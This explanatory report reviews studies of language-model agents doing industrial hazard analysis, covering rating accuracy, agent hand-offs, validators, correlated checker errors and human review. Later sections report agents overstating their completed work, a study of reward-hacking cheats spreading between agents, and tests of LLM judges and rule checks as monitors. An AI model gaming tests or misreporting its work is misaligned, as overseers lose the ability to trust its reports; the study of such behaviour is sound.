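|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 of 18 |

Even the best configuration, GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, gave the right ASIL in only 41.5% of cases. The simple rules are not a safe alternative, because they rate many events C0, which always means QM, so they can underrate a hazardous event as easily as a model can.

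Written reasoning made the ratings more dangerous because the models gave a QM rating to more events that should have had an ASIL. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C events rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 for the ASIL fell from 0.261 to 0.122, below that of the simple rules.

Yet accuracy improved for at least six of the nine models when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B went from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest accuracy in the test. Accuracy probably rose because the models answered "QM" more often. QM is common in the data, so answering it more often makes more answers right, but it also dismisses more of the hazards. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could have picked the more dangerous one. Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models with a numerical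 question, estimating how long a fault can last before it causes harm.

In one of the published errors, a single wrong rating raised the result by two ASIL levels. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards a junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the event S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. According to *SAFARI*, the model focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance available for braking.

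A rough calculation supports the experts. At 40 km/h the car covers 11 metres in the second that a driver might need to react, which leaves 22 metres to stop. That requires a deceleration of about 2.8 m/s², well under half of what hard braking achieves on a dry road. This assumes that the brakes can overcome the unwanted drive force, which an agent would have to look up for the particular car. The model's mistake would add expense, but a model that misjudges stopping distances could equally choose C1 where C3 is right.

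*SAFARI* concludes that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them, but its scores only partly support this. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the descriptions against the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, which is fairly easy when the scenario lists them. The best score for describing the causal chain from the malfunction to the accident was 0.200. Qwen3.6-Max's grades correlated well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs, so the low scores are probably not just due to poor grading.

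However, the models may not have been given some of the details they omitted. In one example, the experts' description mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed with it gives only an urban road, two speeds and a distance. The causal-chain scores may therefore understate how well the models describe hazards, but they do not show that the models describe them well.

The results may not apply to steering or battery faults. The data also contain no ASIL D events, so they cannot show whether a model recognises the most critical events. The nine models tested do not include the best models available in December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with those.

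### Applying a rule and judging its inputs

A 2025 experiment on machinery hazards gave almost the opposite result. Researchers asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, for the performance level required for each of 100 hazards. When the prompt contained the rules of the risk graph, all six models were right in about 99% of cases or more, and they identified every hazard that required the highest level, e. Without the rules, o3-mini was right in only 45% of cases. Instructions to reason step by step were not an adequate substitute for the rules, as accuracy then ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5-mini.

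The two experiments tested different abilities. In the machinery cases, software had generated each description from the correct inputs, so the text stated that the injury was "serious" or that avoidance was "scarcely possible". The model only had to find these words and follow the graph. In *SAFARI*, the model had to work out from speeds and distances whether a driver could avoid the collision.

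For a second set of 100 machinery cases, a safety engineer replaced the standard's terms with language closer to what engineers ordinarily use, such as "repetitive short stops near a moving transmission". Without the rules, several models' scores fell to between 55% and 60%, and including the rules restored much of the loss. But one engineer wrote all these texts to fit answers that were already fixed. On a real machine, nobody has yet decided whether the operator can get a hand out in time, so the agent has to infer it from the machine's speed and the position of the stop button.

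The researchers also added similar past cases to the prompt. With the rules and these examples, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5-mini stayed above 95% on the rewritten cases, but DeepSeek Reasoner dropped to about 72%. When a retrieved example contained the words "scarcely possible", a model could apply that judgement to a hazard people could avoid and rate it too high. An agent that searches old hazard studies for precedents could copy their ratings in the same way.

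The sensible division of labour is for the agent to propose the inputs and for software to look up the level. The tester can then run three versions of each case to find the source of an error:

1. The agent receives the experts' inputs and only has to apply the rule. Any result below 100% is a reason to hand this step to software.
2. The agent receives a complete written description and has to judge the inputs.
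3. The agent receives only the drawings and documents, and has to find the facts before it can judge them.

In the tank example, the arithmetic was right but the alarm should not have been credited, so only the second or third version could reveal the mistake.

Better evidence for the inputs would also make them easier to review. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording fault-injection tests and observations of people next to each controllability rating. A reviewer could then trace a C1 rating to measured reactions. The proposal concerns self-driving vehicles, but an agent could supply the same kind of evidence for an ordinary car.

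### Scores that are too high or too low

Experts have rated language models' risk scores poorly. In the consumer product study, *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, 13 product safety professionals submitted 24 assessments of FMEAs that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in 2023. They rated the completeness of the list of failures at least "good" in 79% of the assessments, but they rated the severity scores "poor" or "fair" in 54%, the likelihood scores in 70% and the detection scores in 65%.

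The experts' comments partly explain this. One objected that ChatGPT gave poor drainage in a dehumidifier, which can flood a house, a severity of only 5. Others found the scores "too severe and too common" and noted that ChatGPT gave no reasons for them. The experts did not supply their own scores, so the study does not show how large the errors were or whether the scores were mostly too high. ChatGPT 3.5 is also far behind current models, but a November 2025 review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, still listed inconsistent scores as a main limitation of FMEAs written by language models.

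Nair and colleagues did measure whether models scored failures higher or lower than people did. Members of their team used ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to find new ways the radiotherapy software could fail, and had the models score them. The team then scored the 79 failures it accepted as new, without looking at the models' scores.

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
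| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (high means hard to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' average RPN was three times that of the experts. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the version with the higher RPN when two models listed the same failure. The experts' scores may also be too low, since several of them had helped develop the software and people may underestimate how badly their own product can fail. A clinic that used the experts' scores and acted on every RPN above 125, the limit from an earlier study, would have acted on only three of the 79 failures, while the models' average RPN was close to that limit.

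*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found the opposite error in cybersecurity. It compared Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 with senior specialists on 18 scenarios. The models' ratings broadly rose and fell with the specialists' ratings, but every model rated the risks lower on average.

Language models therefore do not all err in the same direction when they rate risk, and a company has to measure whether an agent overrates or underrates it on the company's own type of plant. If an agent ranks risks correctly but rates them all too low, the company could adjust the ratings upwards, provided that the error is about the same for minor and fatal hazards. It would have to measure the error again for every new model.

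An agent can save time on scoring without scoring accurately. *AI-augmented failure modes, effects, and criticality analysis (AI-FMECA) for industrial applications* presents a tool that takes the name of a system and lists failure modes and effects for each of its components. The abstract contains claims of large savings in effort but no accuracy figures. Given only a system's name, a tool can draw on what such systems have in common, but a valve's criticality depends on how the particular plant uses it.

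### Probabilities of human error

Some safeguards depend on people, so an analyst has to estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake. Human reliability analysis is a structured way to do this. In IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst divides an action into mental functions such as detecting a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do. The analyst then identifies how each function could fail and which conditions make failure more likely, and uses these to calculate an error probability.

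Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 apply this method to a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The model wrote the accident scenarios itself, without any plant documents, and two experts in the method reviewed its analysis. They found its knowledge of reactors good but its use of the method poor. The model skipped the required scenario description and the task analysis. It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate actions, although operators alternate between them and each affects the other.

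Two of the mistakes directly affect ratings. The model described some working conditions as "positive", but in IDHEAS-ECA a condition can only have no effect or make an error more likely. In a calculation, a positive condition could have made the operators look more reliable than the method allows. The model also called some failure modes "dominant" before anyone had calculated a probability, and an engineer would assume that the word was based on a calculation.

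This is one analysis by a 2025 model, which apparently worked from memory. The machinery experiment suggests that the model would have made fewer of these mistakes if the prompt had included the method's rules. *KRAIL* (2024) takes a similar approach, combining a language model with the data behind the NRC's method to estimate basic error probabilities.

In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes stricter controls. The agent must attach evidence to each rating or mark the rating as needing an analyst's judgement, and a reviewer must be able to see every open assumption before anyone calculates a probability. A general description of the method may define a condition such as staffing, but it cannot be used as evidence of how many operators a particular plant has on shift. Hildebrandt illustrates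 the design with an example but reports no test of whether it improves the ratings.

### Ranking equipment by criticality

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI agent ranks a plant's equipment by criticality and experts check the order. This gap matters because much maintenance work depends on such rankings.

A test could use IBM's distinction between criticality and condition. A pump's criticality depends on how much the plant needs it, whether the pump is new or worn. The tester can describe two identical pumps to the agent, one with a standby and one without, and check that it ranks the one without a standby as more critical. Adding reports of wear to a pump that the plant hardly needs should not move it up the criticality ranking.

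Testers usually compare two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. This figure can stay high even when the agent makes a serious mistake about the most critical machine. Suppose experts rank 20 machines and the ten most critical get continuous monitoring. An agent reproduces the experts' order exactly, except that it moves the most critical machine from first to eleventh place. Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.92, although that machine has lost its monitoring. The tester should therefore count how many of the experts' top ten the agent left out, and examine each omission.

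Plant records can provide a further check. If a machine that the agent ranked low has stopped production several times, its rank needs an explanation. A clean record does not show that a high rank is wrong, because good maintenance can keep a critical machine from failing.

### Checks that need no reference rating

Some errors can be detected without an expert answer. *Re-imagining ISO 26262* lists the basic principle that higher severity or exposure never lowers the ASIL. A tester can give an agent the same collision at 30 and 60 km/h and check that the severity rating does not fall at the higher speed. The test should compare severity ratings rather than ASILs, because the higher speed may be rarer on that road, and the reduced exposure could lower the ASIL.

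An agent should also give equal harms equal severity scores. One expert in the consumer product study noticed that ChatGPT had given different severity scores to several ways a window blind cord could strangle a child. Software can check an agent's worksheet for such inconsistencies by grouping rows with the same consequence.

Hildebrandt suggests withholding a document that the agent needs, such as the procedure page that shows how much time operators have. The agent should report that the information is missing. If it gives a rating anyway, it has made up the basis for that rating, even if the rating happens to be right.

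An agent could pass the first two checks by giving every event the highest severity, so the tester also needs pairs of cases in which the rating should change, such as the same machine with and without a guard over its moving parts.

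## How agents pass on and check each other's work

Two agents can produce a bad maintenance plan together even if one lists hazards well and the other rates them well. The second agent usually sees only what the first one wrote down, so it can repeat an error it has no way of noticing. Adding more agents to check the work helps only if they catch errors that the others miss.

### Arrangements in use

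In one common arrangement, a coordinator sends parts of a task to specialist agents. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) of IBM tested it in *AssetOpsBench*, a benchmark of 141 maintenance questions about a data centre's cooling equipment. One specialist reads sensor data, one links failure modes to the sensors that can reveal them, one makes forecasts, and one handles work orders.

GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks when the coordinator called one specialist at a time and read each answer before choosing the next step, but only 38% when a planner fixed all the steps in advance. No model exceeded 46% with a fixed plan. The difference may come from tasks like one that requested a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The chiller was off and every recent power reading was zero, so the right answer was that the data do not support a forecast. A coordinator that reads the zeros can stop there, whereas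 a fixed plan may send them to the forecasting agent anyway. Letting the specialists ask the coordinator questions raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

Besides the arrangement of the agents, the way they got their data also limited their scores. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports a later test on 139 of these questions, in which the data was stored in a knowledge graph and the model wrote database queries instead of reading files. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did about equally well. The score on questions that need several specialists stayed at 40%, mainly because many of them require a forecast, which a database query cannot make. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that makes the graph database they used. None of the models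 tested is close to the best of December 2026.

In a discussion, agents with different roles work on the same document. *Chat-of-Thought* (Constantinides, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that drafts FMEAs this way. A facilitator agent picks a question from a prepared list, and a second agent passes it to the agent with the most suitable role, such as reliability engineer or quality engineer. That agent answers, and another merges the answers into a summary. In later rounds, the system adds example FMEAs, human feedback and earlier answers to the prompts.

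One role is a "validator" titled subject matter expert, but a language model plays it. Constantinides and colleagues report that human experts also confirmed the output, but they give no figures and do not name the model. Their description explains the design well but is not evidence that a discussion finds more failure modes than a single prompt.

Agents can also work in a chain, where each one receives the previous one's output. *Aegis* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early chain for automatic emergency braking. A "safety manager" agent wrote the HARA, a "safety expert" agent criticised and revised it, and a "verification engineer" agent planned the tests. All three ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, so describing the expert in the prompt as more professional than the manager could not give it knowledge the model lacked.

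The scores improved when Shi and colleagues added the expert, and again when they added document search and self-criticism. The full version of Aegis outscored GPT-4o working alone, both when GPT-4o did the scoring and when human safety managers did so without knowing which system had written the work. However, the managers had suggested improvements to the prompts, and they scored only one output from GPT-4o against more than five from Aegis. They scored the safety requirements and test cases, so the scores do not measure how many hazards the chain missed.

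Finally, one agent can judge another's work. Patel and colleagues compared possible judges with four human experts on a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts in only 69% of its judgements (κ = 0.44), so they chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed more closely. They also examined 881 runs and found 122 cases in which an agent had overstated what it had completed. A judge that relies on the agent's closing summary would accept such work.

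### A wrongly credited alarm in a chain

Suppose three agents work on the fuel tank. The hazard agent writes that the level sensor can stick and the tank can overfill, and lists the high-level alarm as a safeguard. It does not record that the alarm uses the same sensor.

The rating agent receives this row without the drawing. It therefore credits the alarm and, as in the original tank study, asks for a cut-off with a risk reduction factor of 20 instead of 200.

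The maintenance agent receives only the factor and has to decide how often technicians should test the cut-off. For a single device, engineers often use this approximation:

probability of failure when needed = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose the device develops a dangerous hidden fault 0.02 times a year. A factor of 200 allows a failure probability of 0.005, which requires a test every six months. A factor of 20 allows 0.05, so the agent schedules a test every five years.

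The maintenance plan now contains a correct calculation and no mention of the alarm. An engineer who reviews only the plan has no reason to question the five years. The alarm will also pass its scheduled test if the technician feeds it an artificial high reading, because the alarm itself works and the problem is in the sensor that supplies its real reading.

Errors spread in a similar way in other kinds of agent systems. In 95 failed runs of general-purpose agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. The first symptom appeared a median of five steps after an invented fact and 8.5 steps after a misread observation, though there were only ten misreadings. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained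 evidence against the error that no agent used, comparable to the drawing in the tank example.

### What a hand-off has to carry

The rating agent could have caught the mistake if the hazard agent had passed on more than the word "alarm". A useful record for the alarm might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Instrument diagram 12: the alarm takes its signal from level sensor LT-1 |
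| Assumptions | The diagram matches the wiring on site, and an operator has ten minutes to respond |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has traced the cable |
| Version | Diagram revision C, study draft 3, and the model and prompt that produced the row |
| Review status | Proposed by an agent, not yet reviewed by an engineer |

The first field alone exposes the error, because the accident starts with the failure of LT-1. Equinor's hand-off record for LOPA also requires traceable evidence for each barrier. The version matters because somebody may rewire the alarm or revise the diagram after the hazard agent has finished, and the rating agent would then be using outdated information.

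*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that a reader of a free-form summary cannot tell which statements the system's records confirm, which rest on one person's memory and which are in dispute. One remedy is to separate them, as *Handoff Debt* (2026) does in an example from software development. It lists facts recorded by the computer, such as changed files and test results, apart from the previous agent's notes and remaining doubts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru label every fact that a language model added to their graph so that a later user can distinguish it from plant data, although the label does not show whether the fact is true.

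An agent's uncertainty is more useful as a list of open questions than as a percentage. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes agents whose reports include a confidence rating and separate fields for assumptions and limitations. Nobody had calibrated the ratings by comparing them with how often the agents were right. If a report says that nobody has traced the cable, an engineer can go and trace it, whereas a rating of "90% confident that the alarm is independent" leaves the engineer with nothing specific to check.

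Restrictions need particular care because they weaken as agents rephrase them. "Do not credit the alarm until an engineer has traced its cable" can become "consider the independence of the alarm", which no longer forbids crediting it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) proposes four fields for recording a restriction: whether the next agent must stop, what remains unresolved, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. For the alarm, these would be "no credit", "cable not traced", "instrument engineer" and "calculate without the alarm".

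*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) requires a receiving agent to open the actual documents, check their versions and re-examine the evidence before it relies on an earlier decision. An agent that verifies a calculation may not treat an error-free program run as engineering approval. Agents cannot override the conditions for putting a result into use, even if they all agree.

### How errors add up

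Suppose that four agents read the drawing, list the hazards, rate them and plan the maintenance. Each handles 95% of rows correctly, nobody checks the results, and an error at any step spoils the row. The share of rows that are right at the end is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

In a study with 200 rows, about 37 would be wrong, although each agent alone looks quite reliable.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no agent corrects an earlier error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for chains of agents, but treats the resulting error rate as a rough upper limit because later agents can correct earlier errors. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the opposite case, in which an agent replaces a right answer it received with a wrong one.

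Both effects matter when a company adds a checker after each step. If the checker repairs 80% of the errors and never changes a correct row, each step becomes 99% reliable and the chain 96%. If the checker also spoils 2% of the correct rows, each step is only 97.1% reliable and the chain 89%. A test of a checker should therefore include correct rows and count how many the checker spoils.

How the agents are connected also determines how far an error can spread. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how each agent responds to misleading input and which agents then receive its response. If the hazard agent's row goes to the rating agent, the maintenance agent and the purchasing agent at once, a correction by the rating agent does not reach the other two. A tester can measure how far an error spreads by running the chain twice and comparing the two maintenance plans. The first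 run uses the correct tank drawing, and the second uses a drawing that wrongly shows the alarm on its own sensor.

### Checking with a model, a simulation or rules

A checker can be another language model, a simulation of the consequences, or a program that applies fixed rules. Some systems combine them. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates each recovery action an agent proposes for a faulty plant and then applies fixed checks to it. If an action fails, the agent tries again, and if it finds no acceptable action in time, a separate safety system takes over.

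*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It simulated an acetone plant with 22 alarms and 11 automatic protective functions in 20 scenarios, each with a set of faults, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum or lost cooling. An agent could start a standby pump, reduce the feed or change a target value, but could not switch off the protective functions. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

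They tested each agent with five set-ups:

- **No validation:** the plant carries out any command that the system can execute.
- **Model as judge:** a second call to the same language model approves or rejects the action.
- **Simulation:** a copy of the plant model predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Rules:** a program checks the agent's evidence, authority and procedure, and whether the agent has named the hazard.
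- **Rules and simulation:** the action must pass the rules and a 30-minute prediction.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Set-up | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Model as judge | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Simulation | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Rules and simulation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

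Rules greatly improved the results of the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, while the judge made them slightly worse. Validation made little difference to the three stronger models. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small, and the results do not show how much the best models of December 2026 would gain from any of these checks.

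Validation mattered more for GPT-5 nano under another procedure, which let it act every five minutes while a fault lasted and so gave it more chances to do harm. The plant stopped nine times without validation and 11 times with the judge, but five times with simulation alone, five with rules alone and six with both. In one scenario, the agent without validation lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which made the drum empty faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. With simulation, the agent reduced the feed instead and kept the drum from running empty.

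The rules may have improved Llama 3.2 3B's performance mainly by getting it to act, rather than by blocking bad actions. Without validation, the model did nothing when a single pump failed, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required the model to fill in a form about its evidence and the hazard, and filling in the form may itself have led it to act. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of blocking bad actions.

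Each check also has weaknesses. When Vyas and Mercangöz submitted deliberately improper actions in the 20 scenarios, the rules blocked 12 of them. The simulation used an exact copy of the plant, which no company has. The judge was the same model as the one it was judging, so it shared any misconceptions.

OperAItor tests operating actions, so some of its results may not carry over to hazard studies. An operator has minutes to act, so it matters that simulation raised GPT-5 nano's time per decision from about 8 seconds without validation to 118 seconds. A hazard study takes days, which easily leaves time for two minutes of simulation per row. However, operators soon see whether an action worked, while a missing row in a hazard study may have no visible effect for years.

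For the tank alarm, a fixed rule is the best of these checks if the record names the sensors. A program can then compare the alarm's sensor with the failed sensor and reject the credit whenever they match. Meta-STPA's validators look for patterns in text, so they would need a field that names the sensors to do this.

A simulation would reveal the problem only if its model connects the alarm to LT-1. If the modeller gave the alarm its own signal, the simulated alarm would sound and appear to confirm the mistake. OperAItor could not reveal this kind of error in its protective functions, because they respond to the true state of the simulated plant rather than to a sensor that can fail.

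A language model is the least predictable checker, but it can detect problems that no rule or simulation covers, such as a note in an old maintenance report that the alarm never sounds. Using a model in addition to the rules therefore makes sense, provided it cannot overrule them.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

The same dirt, power cut or installation mistake can disable two sensors, so safety engineers estimate what share of failures has a common cause rather than assuming that the sensors fail independently. The same reasoning applies to agents that check each other's work.

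Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in a study. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause. The shared misses are 30% of 10%, or 3% of all errors. The other 7% for each checker overlap only by chance:

0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.035

Together the checkers miss about 3.5% of the errors, three and a half times as many as they would if they erred independently. A third checker with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 3.0%, and adding more like it would never bring the figure below 3%.

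The assumed 30% is close to what researchers have measured on other tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. They tested 15 open models and calculated how often both accepted the same false statement:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they are independent. If each model misses 10% of cases, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The measured correlation was 0.25 for the models' written answers and 0.28 for answers that the researchers read from the models' internal activity. At those correlations, both models would miss the same case about 3.3% and 3.5% of the time, respectively.

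Other measurements are less encouraging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. These are errors in estimated probabilities, so the figure cannot be used in the formula for missed errors. It may be more relevant to risk ratings, where three models could all underestimate how often an accident happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Such models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

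Nobody appears to have measured these correlations for hazard studies. A company could measure them by planting faults and counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss.

Choosing models from different developers can do little to reduce the errors they share. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' answers, the share rose slightly. Making one checker more accurate can reduce shared misses more than making the two checkers less alike. For example, if two checkers each miss 10% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same statement 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving one checker's misses at the original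 correlation reduces it to 2.9%.

Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same wrong document. If the instrument diagram shows a separate sensor that nobody installed, both will probably accept the alarm, however differently their developers trained them. A checker that works from other evidence, such as the cable list or the records of past alarm tests, is more likely to detect the missing sensor.

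Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no expert answers. The tester asks both models about two opposite statements, such as "the alarm uses the gauge's sensor" and "the alarm does not use the gauge's sensor". A model that accepts both has made a mistake. But if both models accept the wrong statement and reject the right one, their answers are consistent, so the check does not detect the error.

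### Agents that copy each other

Agents that read each other's work can make errors that they would not have made alone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a false statement spreads when agents reuse it as context, until most of them accept it and continue to do so in later rounds. Agreement at the end of a discussion like Chat-of-Thought's is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is correct. If the "reliability engineer" writes first that the alarm is independent, the "quality engineer" may just repeat the claim.

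Agents can copy shortcuts as well as facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and only a forbidden trick could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When working alone, 7% of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but they stayed visible in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

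The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company should test the model it uses in its own setting.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But agents face similar temptations in a hazard study, as shown by the datasheets wrongly marked as final in Schweidtmann's ammonia project. If a platform accepts such an entry and shows it to agents working on other parts of the plant, those agents may wrongly mark their own work as final too.

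Vaid found that among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Starting a new session for each section of the plant may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. Removing a rejected entry from the shared record is probably safer than leaving it there with a label. It is probably also safer for a checking agent to finish its own analysis before it sees anyone else's.

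### Voting on hazards and safeguards

Another way to combine agents is to have several answer the same question and accept the majority's answer. This works well if their errors are independent, but they usually are not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

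9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and with the same correlation, adding more models could not raise that figure above 2.6. On the main set of questions, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

A vote also cannot produce an answer that none of the models gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That share is only 17 problems, and some have probably become solvable since then. The paper also found that, on science questions, the models failed together more often when they had to write an answer, as an agent in a hazard study does, than when they could choose from a list.

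More often, only a minority of agents give the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

A majority vote is the wrong way to combine agents' lists of hazards, because it discards any hazard that only a minority of them find. If one agent out of 15 notices that an operator could send petrol to the wrong tank, an engineer should see that hazard. Suppose three agents each have a 60% chance of finding a hazard and work independently. A majority finds it 65% of the time, but at least one agent finds it 94% of the time. The advantage of keeping every hazard is smaller if the agents' errors are correlated, and the engineer also has to remove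 the false hazards that any of the agents list.

The reasoning is reversed for safeguards, because the dangerous mistake is accepting a wrong entry. If one agent objects that the alarm shares a sensor, that should be enough to suspend the credit until an engineer has checked it, even if every other agent accepts the alarm.

Mistakes in matching rows also distort a vote. "Operator selects the wrong tank", "petrol routed to T-3 instead of T-5" and "misdirected transfer causes overflow" may all describe the same event, but if software fails to match them, each gets one vote and a majority rule discards all three. Software that matches too loosely can treat different events as the same one. Chat-of-Thought removes duplicates by measuring how many word sequences two entries share, so if the threshold is too low, it could delete a row about an outlet valve as a duplicate of one about the inlet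 valve.

Agents can make matching easier by recording the equipment tag, cause, deviation and consequence in separate fields. The tags then distinguish the two valves, even if the sentences describing them are similar. An engineer would still need to judge whether the three descriptions of the petrol transfer match, because the first and third do not name a tank.

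## What review by engineers adds and what it misses

The last check on a hazard study, however many agents work on it, is usually an engineer who reads the draft and corrects it. This review works best on errors that appear in the draft. If a row for the fuel tank lists opening the inlet valve as a way to stop an overflow, an engineer can compare it with the drawing and will probably notice the mistake. A missing hazard has no row to check, so the engineer has to think of it unaided, right after reading dozens of plausible rows on other subjects.

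Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who monitored a simulated flight with a highly reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, much as a reviewer can miss a hazard that a draft leaves out. They also followed wrong advice when valid instruments contradicted it.

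### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this concern mathematically. The "shadow" is the way an engineer's thinking narrows after they read an AI's analysis. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI with general knowledge of robotics may list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how a person with dementia might react to a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list may then consider only the hazards on it.

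In the model, four mechanisms reduce a reviewer's ability to find what the AI missed. Each leaves a share of that ability.

| Mechanism | What happens | Assumed share left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The draft suggests what counts as a hazard, so other kinds become harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking rows has a clear end and visible progress, so the engineer does that instead of searching for new hazards | 0.3 |
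| Confidence | The engineer doubts, and sometimes drops, a hazard that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. The AI's draft therefore leaves 35 of every 100 issues for the reviewer to find. The next table applies the mechanisms one after another.

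| Mechanisms included | Found by the reviewer, out of 35 | Total found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 94.8 |
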